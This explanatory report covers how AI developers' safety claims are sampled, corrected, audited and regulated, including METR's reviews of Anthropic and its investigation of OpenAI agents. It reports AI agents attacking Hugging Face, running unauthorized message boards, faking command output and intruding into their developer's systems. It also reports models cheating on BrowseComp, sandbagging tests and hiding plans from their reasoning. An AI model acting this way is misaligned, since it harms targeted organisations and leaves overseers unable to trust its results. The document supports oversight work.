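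The developer has every transcript, so it should read many more than it sends. It should also sample where an error would do the most damage. In the test of the biology filter with new prompts, the grader marked 25 answers as useful to an attacker and 475 as harmless. The most damaging error would be a useful answer marked as harmless. If an expert reads 59 of the 475 and finds no such errors, the rest could still include more than 20 useful answers, which would nearly double the reported failure rate of 5%. Reading 299 would lower that possible number to fewer than five, but by then the expert might as well read all 475.

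The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reader notices every error. If the reader notices only half of them, 59 clean transcripts support a bound of about 10%, not 5%. The developer should draw the sample by computer, because people tend to pick transcripts that are short or easy to understand, and should record the method used.

Models can read much larger samples. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Sonnet 4.5 looked for signs that the tested model had refused, given deliberately wrong answers or held back. If all 1,000 transcripts were clean, the upper bound on the rate of problems would be 0.3%, but only for problems that Sonnet 4.5 can recognise.

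People therefore need to check the model's work, including the transcripts it did not flag. When Anthropic searched the contractors' 133 million exchanges for misuse, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the safeguard tests. This shows whether the flagged transcripts deserved concern. To estimate how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 had missed, staff would have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, and The Next Web mentions no such sample.

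### Keeping and correcting the record

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to control the quality and integrity of their model documentation, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alterations. They must also update it when relevant information changes and keep old versions until 10 years after the model goes on the market. The chapter's documentation form has spaces for a version number and the date of the last update.

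The duty covers the facts in the Form but not test results. It sets no method for quality control and only encourages signatories to follow "established protocols and technical standards", without naming any. A developer could reasonably meet it by following the eight steps above, limiting access to the master copy and recording every edit. The rules for the Model Report are more specific about corrections and require each update to include a changelog explaining how and why the report changed.

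Anthropic's correction of the Sonnet 4.6 system card shows what such an entry can look like. The card came out on 17 February 2026 with scores on BrowseComp, a test in which models search the web for facts that are hard to find. Anthropic later improved its method for detecting cheating and found cases that the old method had missed. On 6 March, it added a changelog directly after the title page:

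| Test | Old score | New score | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | Found 9 more improper solutions and marked them wrong |
| Several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | Found 11 improper solutions, blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again; 5 were still correct |

The entry gives both scores, the reason and the affected sections, and links to a longer explanation. It also discloses that Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so scores for the others may still be slightly too high.

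The entry is specific enough for a reader to check. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so losing nine of them lowers a score by 0.71 points, as reported. In the second test, 6 of the 11 solutions became wrong, which should lower the score by 0.47 points if the test used all the questions. The reported drop is 0.55 points, which corresponds to seven questions. There may be a simple explanation, and one question hardly matters, but step two should catch this kind of mismatch before publication.

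Other corrections are short but important. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that on 10 February the company changed its description of an earlier commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". The new wording matches the original promise but covers fewer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 originally described a test as having a limit of 1 million tokens, although its token budget was unlimited. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation from a different model and updated an outside evaluator's findings to match the latest version of the evaluator's report. Simply sending outside evaluators the final draft would probably have caught the outdated findings.

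After release, Anthropic changed some of the safeguards described in its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) system card and rewrote their description throughout the card. A log should label this as a change to the product, not a correction, because the old description was true of the earlier safeguards. Someone investigating an incident from the first week will need that old description.

A changelog helps only people who open the document again, so a developer that corrects a result should also notify everyone it sent the original to, such as regulators, government testers and customers who asked for it. The notice should state whether the correction affects the report's conclusion. If a correction raises the reported failure rate from 5% to 6%, most customers can keep using the model, but a hospital supplier that chose it because the rate was below 6% has to reconsider that choice.

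## Checking a developer's report from outside

A hospital supplier that receives a correction still has only the developer's word that the new figure is right. Outsiders can check a developer's claims in six ways. The table starts with the method that needs the least access. The false statements in it are invented examples.

| Method | A false statement it could catch | What it would probably miss |
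|---|---|---|
| Reading the report for gaps | A total that contradicts the figures beneath it | A false figure that fits all the others |
| Repeating tests through public access | "Every customer gets the filter", when one cloud platform lacks it | Anything about a model that only staff use |
| Testing with special access | "The model cannot do this", when the developer's testers barely tried | How the company trained the model and what staff do with it |
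| Inspecting logs and questioning staff | "A few agents took part", when hundreds did | Events outside the records that the company hands over |
| Embedding evaluators in the company | "A person reviews every change to the training code", when staff skip the review in busy weeks | Problems in teams that the evaluators never visit |
| Full audit | A claim that the company's managers know to be false | Honest tests that predict little about real use |

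*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an outside check deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no outside check can currently rule out that a determined company is deceiving its auditor.

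### Reading and scoring reports

Outsiders can look for gaps in a developer's public reports without its permission, and this can reveal a real problem. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 employees it had surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of them had first answered differently, according to the model's system card. Anyone who compared the two documents could have asked why those five changed their answers.

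Some researchers read many companies' documents in this way and score the companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, rates companies on 100 items of information about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Changes to the items and the addition of new companies may explain part of the fall.

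In December 2025, a team that included researchers from the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

The index measures what companies disclose and the framework scores measure what they promise, so neither shows whether the disclosures are accurate or the promises are kept. A company could earn the same point for an invented energy figure as for a measured one, or ignore a framework that scored well. The scores are still useful to an auditor because missing items show where to start asking questions.

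### Repeating tests through public access

Suppose the invented system card says that 5% of new harmful prompts get past the biology filter. An outsider writes 100 prompts of her own, and 12 get through. If the true rate were 5%, she would see 12 or more only about 0.4% of the time. This gives her a good reason to ask for the developer's prompts, but it doesn't show that the developer lied, since hers may be harder.

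An outside tester may lose her account because a developer's monitoring can't easily distinguish a tester from a criminal. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established practices. Open models avoid this problem because a tester can run them on her own computers. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

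Members of the public can't test whether a developer's safeguards work on systems they can't access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. A customer who tested Claude during those months would have found the filters working.

### Testing with special access

Besides government testers, some private evaluators get access that customers don't have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR could test internal models and read their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It gave each company a private report. METR (2026) says the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control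 over its public report.

The raw reasoning helps because it may show a model planning to fail a test on purpose. But if the developer penalized the model in training for writing such plans, the model may have learned to leave them out. A tester who sees only the finished model can't easily tell whether this happened.

METR therefore gives the developer an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that testing alone can't confirm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces one. The developer has to say, for example, whether:

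- it trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability;
- it trained the written reasoning to look acceptable to people;
- the model ever appeared to play dumb during training;
- the outside testers' access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company.

In the 2025 review, Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company had made the error honestly and would probably have published it if nobody had asked.

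METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, in case the answers were wrong. It had interviewed only one by the time it published. That volunteer's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one account is weak evidence that a large company's answers are accurate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published three reviews of Anthropic's own argument about risk and one investigation of an incident at OpenAI. It accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

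| Subject | Time | What METR saw | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, written and spoken answers | Anthropic checked for confidential information and changed nothing |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto the review; METR reworded one minor point |
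| Automated research, in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | The survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations and monitoring results | Anthropic could veto the review; it redacted nothing |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Six days on site in July and August 2026 | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the scope and terms of the work |

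In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it agreed less often with the reasoning. An earlier version of its review of the pilot report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, mostly because Anthropic changed the report in response.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also assessed the report's five redactions. METR considered the reasons for them appropriate, except that it would have labelled one "public safety and operational security" instead of just "public safety". It also thought Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside. Readers can't make this judgment themselves because they can't see the redacted text. A developer that expects readers to accept its redactions should have an outside reviewer check them in every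 major report.

Anthropic told METR's reviewers privately that one of its sabotage tests had a flawed method, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than reported. Although the error had made the model look more dangerous than it was, METR still became slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. That seems right, since Anthropic may have missed other mistakes too.

The clearest example of an outsider catching a false statement is in the review of the section on automated research. Anthropic counted one employee among those who didn't believe the model had met the threshold, but this person, one of the five who had first answered differently, never directly said so. Anthropic thought they had been answering another question. The accurate statement was that 15 participants thought, after follow-up, that the chance was below 50%, and one hadn't directly answered. METR expected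 Anthropic to correct the error.

The survey was weak evidence even with the right count. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have ticked it while thinking the chance was 40%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed with the report's conclusion only because of its own tests and because months had passed without a credible report that the model was automating research.

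METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. When the review began in March, the filters on the contractors' platforms were still off. Nobody can say whether METR would have found this if it had reviewed those sections, but a reader told that an outsider had reviewed "the Risk Report" could easily have assumed that the review covered them. Developers should list the sections reviewed next to the reviewer's name.

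Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its August report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have asked for an external review of that report but had not.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, to examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three people worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the records with OpenAI's own models.

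The investigators' main finding was that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, not one or two as earlier reports had suggested (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Testing the model afterwards could not have established how many agents were involved.

METR's findings depended heavily on how OpenAI selected the records. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The larger set led METR to expand and revise its findings. An investigator should ask how the company chose the records, then check whether they contain a few events taken from another source. METR did this by picking 100 messages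 at random and looking in the records for the agents that had written them.

Reading all the transcripts would also have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work, even if each had only a million tokens, and many had several million. So the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 of the transcripts contained commands whose output the attacking agents had faked. The fakes METR noticed were small experiments, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

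OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorized message boards that its agents had used in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had been effective and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They could therefore check what OpenAI said about how many agents took part, but not whether it had fixed the cause.

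METR's investigation also did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which METR did not see before publication. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but that is also OpenAI's own description.

OpenAI limited METR to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had over 100. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. A statement like this does the company no harm and lets readers know whether to worry about the gaps.

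METR also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. That would solve the problem of incentives, since crash investigators don't need an airline's invitation.

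### Evaluators who work inside the company

An investigator who arrives after an incident knows what to look for. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company over a longer period and can find problems that nobody has asked about. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that a person reviews every change to the training code. An evaluator with an employee's access could open last month's changes and count how many a person had reviewed.

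In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to what its own risk teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

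Other evaluators get weaker terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Readers should therefore check the reviewer's tier before giving a review much weight.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

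1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is a good way to set up an outside check, because each claim could turn out to be false. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. The attestation rule may keep some true statements out of the report, but a company will find it harder to disown a formal attestation later than a remark in a meeting.

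In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-level access. The blogger thezvi welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of this pledge. The agreements give evaluators some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. Since the terms can change within weeks, every published assessment should include the contract's rules on redaction and approval.

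An evaluator's financial ties to the developer are another concern. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an organisation that takes no fee, though it may well do honest work.

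Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened employees will tell an evaluator less. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

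Six people can't examine everything, so the evaluators should publish a list of what they didn't cover. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He sells security services, so he may favour more auditing, but six people is a small team by comparison.

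### Full audits

Brundage and colleagues define a *frontier AI audit* as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would compare the company's practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. They would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

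The main difference from METR's reviews is that the auditor would decide where to look. An auditor of the whole organisation could have asked Anthropic to list every way of accessing its models and found the contractors' unfiltered platforms.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its filters. The proposal therefore asks auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when a condition fails. For example, a finding about a filter might hold only for one version and for customers who use the API.

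Even a perfect audit would be limited by what the tests can show. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside that specific setting. An auditor could correctly confirm that a model passed all 13 sabotage scenarios and still not know how it would behave in a different one.

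Several of the proposal's listed authors work for organisations that sell or perform such assessments, so they would gain from wider auditing. Their remedies partly address this. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. They also want an "auditor of auditors", like the US body that oversees public companies' accountants, with the power to withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

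### What the law adds

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. Only California's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the law's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. These companies have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Damage to a company's reputation would probably be a stronger deterrent.

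The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects most honest mistakes. The miscounted survey answer would probably qualify, if the law applied. The case is harder if a developer writes that its filters cover everyone and later finds a platform without them. If nobody knew, the statement was made in good faith, so the attorney general would have to argue that making it without trying a test prompt on each platform was unreasonable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the personal blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic had not noticed its own gap earlier, so developers do miss such gaps. A developer that has done the claim-by-claim check has a much better defence.

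The ban also depends on someone discovering the falsehood, and employees are best placed to do so. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law doesn't list private evaluators among the protected recipients, so an employee who finds a false claim is safer telling the attorney general than telling an evaluator such as METR. Lawmakers could fix this by also protecting disclosures to evaluators the company has invited in.

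The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, which the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Office can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code, if the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

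Unlike METR, the AI Office can check a developer's report without being invited. The random samples in a Model Report can help officials decide where to use this power.

Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028. An audit can mean anything from reading the company's documents to inspecting its logs, so the auditor should state the assurance level or describe its access in as much detail as METR did. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register is safer, because developers have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier if a certificate protects them in court.

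At the federal level, developers have made only a voluntary promise. In the White House Accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord does not specify what the auditor may see or publish. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil the accord.

### Testing "trust but verify"

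The main criticism of SB 53 is that it makes companies publish claims without requiring anyone to check them systematically. A large developer must describe the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. *Trust but Verify* responds that government bodies can verify these claims, but concedes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

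The cases from 2025 and 2026 give more support for trusting companies than for relying on outsiders to verify their reports. Anthropic disclosed its filter gap and published criticism of its own report. OpenAI gave investigators more data when they asked. But every outside check described here that relied on non-public information depended on the company's agreement, and the company usually had a say in what was checked. When METR reviewed the section on automated research, the filters were off in a different area, which it had not been asked to examine. SB 53 does not give any California office a routine right to test a model or inspect a developer's logs. The attorney general can investigate, but only with a reason to suspect a violation.

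Opponents of compulsory checks have four main worries. The most practical is the shortage of auditors. METR now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and its six-day investigation needed three researchers from METR or Redwood. If every large developer needed a deep audit in January 2028, there would probably not be enough qualified people, and companies would hire whoever was available.

Cost is a smaller problem for developers than for auditors. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation cost about $67,000 a day, which is trivial for OpenAI but not for a non-profit. An auditor that depends on free credits has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that supplies them. The law could require developers to provide the computing an audit needs on fixed terms, so that it no longer looks like a favour.

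Developers also fear leaks. Reuters reports that they discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban is reasonable for individuals, but it would have kept METR out of one of the two companies if it had applied to whole organisations. Having staff watch the evaluators is worse, because few employees would report a problem to an evaluator while a manager's representative was in the room. Keeping the most sensitive records on the developer's own computers, and letting a few named auditors read them there, would protect secrets with less harm to the evaluation.

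The last and most serious worry is capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they check. Voluntary arrangements make it worse because a company can stop inviting a strict auditor. A public body could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all large developers. The company would still have to cooperate, but it could no longer replace the auditor for being strict.

California could start with annual spot checks, which are much smaller than a full audit. The state could pick a few claims at random from each large developer's framework and release reports, and require the evidence for them. If a report contains 100 claims and five are false, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one false one. The company would not know in advance which 20, so it would have to keep evidence for all of them. Spot checks need far fewer experts than examining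 the whole company, and expose fewer secrets. They would not find a platform that the reports never mention, so the state should also test one or two routes from the developer's own list.

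## Finding out whether recipients can use what they receive

A report can pass every spot check and still be useless to its recipient. It may arrive after the decision it should have informed. It may give a 2% failure rate to an official who doesn't know whether 2% is good. It may use a different test from the previous report, so nobody can tell whether the model has improved. It may also reach someone who can't act on it. Anthropic reportedly briefed CISA, which helps defend America's critical infrastructure, about the risks of Mythos Preview, but the think tank IFP notes that CISA still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

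A developer can check a report's accuracy against its own records. To find out whether the report is useful, it needs the recipients' help.

### Four tests of usefulness

The most direct test is to give recipients only the report and ask them to make a real decision from it. A government tester would choose which attacks to try first, and a hospital supplier would decide whether to adopt the model. Someone who has seen all the evidence decides the same question separately. If the two disagree, the report probably left out something important or made it hard to find.

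A stricter test uses two versions of a report. In one, the invented biology filter lets through 2% of harmful prompts. In the other, it lets through 12% and the developer has no fix. Six officials read each version, knowing that it is an exercise, and decide whether the model is safe enough to release. If both groups reject the model equally often, the report isn't conveying the difference. But twelve readers can reveal only a large effect. If five of six reject the bad version and one of six rejects the good one, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

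Readers should also write down the questions they still have. If the answer appears late in the document, the developer should move it forward. If the developer knows the answer but left it out, the developer should add it or record the reason for omitting it. If nobody knows the answer, the question may belong in the next round of testing.

Recipients can count the disclosures that changed a decision. People are bad at remembering what they would have decided without a report, so an official should write down a provisional decision before opening it. The count should include reports that confirmed a decision and let the official stop investigating, because otherwise only alarming reports would seem useful.

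An important American evaluation seems to have failed this test in June 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the company took it offline, but the results seem to have had little influence on the government's decision. Better evaluations might not have helped, because no federal official or company is legally required to listen to CAISI.

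Urgent notices need a drill. The developer sends a notice, clearly marked as an exercise, at an awkward time, and everyone who handles it records when they received it and what they did. Here is an invented result:

| Time | Event | Hours since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, midnight | An engineer "discovers" an attack on a water company | 0 |
| Saturday, 03:00 | The developer emails the state office | 3 |
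| Monday, 08:00 | An official opens the email | 56 |
| Monday, 11:00 | The official reaches the right person at a cybersecurity agency | 59 |
| Monday, 15:00 | The agency phones the water company | 63 |

The developer met even the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, but the water company heard nothing for two and a half days. Most of the delay came from an inbox that nobody read over the weekend. A round-the-clock phone number would fix that. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing escalation procedures and getting to know outside contacts in advance, but its brief includes no results from any drill.

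### What studies of model cards measured

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card. That is 43%, although the paper's text gives 44.2%. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but many of their cards left out what a cautious user would most want to know:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
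|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A Hugging Face user study found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write, which may explain part of the gap.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding model cards increases downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged almost 600 words. They added the cards in two batches and measured how downloads changed from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 11% to 48%). In the batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The Thanksgiving holiday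 may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the results are too mixed to show that cards reliably increase downloads.

Downloads are also a poor measure of a model card's usefulness. Someone may download a model because its long card looks professional, without reading the card. A card that helps hospitals avoid an unsuitable model is useful, but it would reduce downloads.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 newer model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. The share with evaluation information is much higher than in 2022, but the two studies used different samples and methods, so we can't tell from the difference how much practice improved.

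Both studies examined what the cards contained, not whether readers understood them or made better choices because of them. Most of the models covered were also far less capable than a frontier model. A developer therefore can't learn from these studies whether a regulator or a customer will understand its system card. The two-version test above would be a cheap way to start finding out.

### The OECD's reporting framework

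A scheme run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, provides more evidence about recipients. In 2023, the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer 39 questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions are in seven sections and cover subjects such as identifying risks, security and handling incidents. The reports mainly describe a company's practices, whereas a system card describes a model.

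*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports that companies had filed by late November 2025. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one focused on models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which the company could later change or delete.

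Many questions were about whether an organisation did something, and companies often answered without explaining how. They described testing their models but rarely gave error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. A hospital supplier comparing two developers could learn that both test their models by attacking them, but not which does it better.

Bogen and colleagues also interviewed people involved with the framework and received 110 survey responses, more from researchers than from any other group. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not its details. Respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among ordinary customers is probably lower. The survey collected opinions and did not test anyone's decisions.

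The clearest benefits went to the companies writing the reports. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, based on the first 19 reports, says that participants found the process helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for what. This is some evidence that disclosure improves a company's own practices, but it comes from companies that chose to take part, and the OECD does not measure whether their models became safer.

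Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the review, and one of the review's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The review still criticises large companies, noting that those under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and refer readers to their own publications instead.

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched a second version, with a simpler structure and separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that use AI. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. The next review will draw on reports filed by 1 September. In that review, the OECD could ask customers and officials to choose between two companies using only the companies' reports.

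### Standard templates and free-form reports

The first version of the framework let companies choose their own format, which made their disclosures inconsistent. Brundage and colleagues found the same problem in reports on outside audits, which vary widely in template, substance and style.

A standard template makes reports easier to compare and omissions easier to see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave seven companies four weeks, with possible extensions, to prepare reports on the same 100 items. Six others, including Anthropic and xAI, did not submit reports, so the researchers filled in the template themselves using public information.

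Companies may avoid uncomfortable subjects when they choose what to disclose. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Still, a company given a template with a row for misalignment would have to write something there or leave the row visibly blank.

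Saeri and colleagues also want companies to state which measures address which risks. This would help readers more than separate lists of risks and measures, because a long list of measures can make it hard to notice that none of them addresses the most serious risk.

A developer may complete a template without much thought. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental-impact sections in their sample appeared to come from tools that automatically write part of the model card. The tools produced real, useful information about emissions, but a developer could fill in a row about misalignment just as mechanically.

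Templates also fit new risks badly. A form written in 2024 would probably not have included a question about whether a company's agents had set up their own message boards. A common format also can't make test results fully comparable. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the government required them to report them. Emissions are easier to compare than AI test results, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every company's report, while a filter's failure rate depends on who wrote the test prompts.

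Bogen and colleagues suggest combining a stable core with sections that change more often, which seems right for frontier models too. The core could take its basic facts from the EU's Model Documentation Form and its test details from STREAM. The developer would then answer an open question about what important risk the form leaves out. If several developers name the same risk, the next edition should include it.

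### What three recipients can handle

Recipients with little time need to decide what to read or test first:

| Recipient | What it receives | What should come first | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Briefings and early access to models | Dangers that only the government has the knowledge to test | General ability tests that the developer has already run well |
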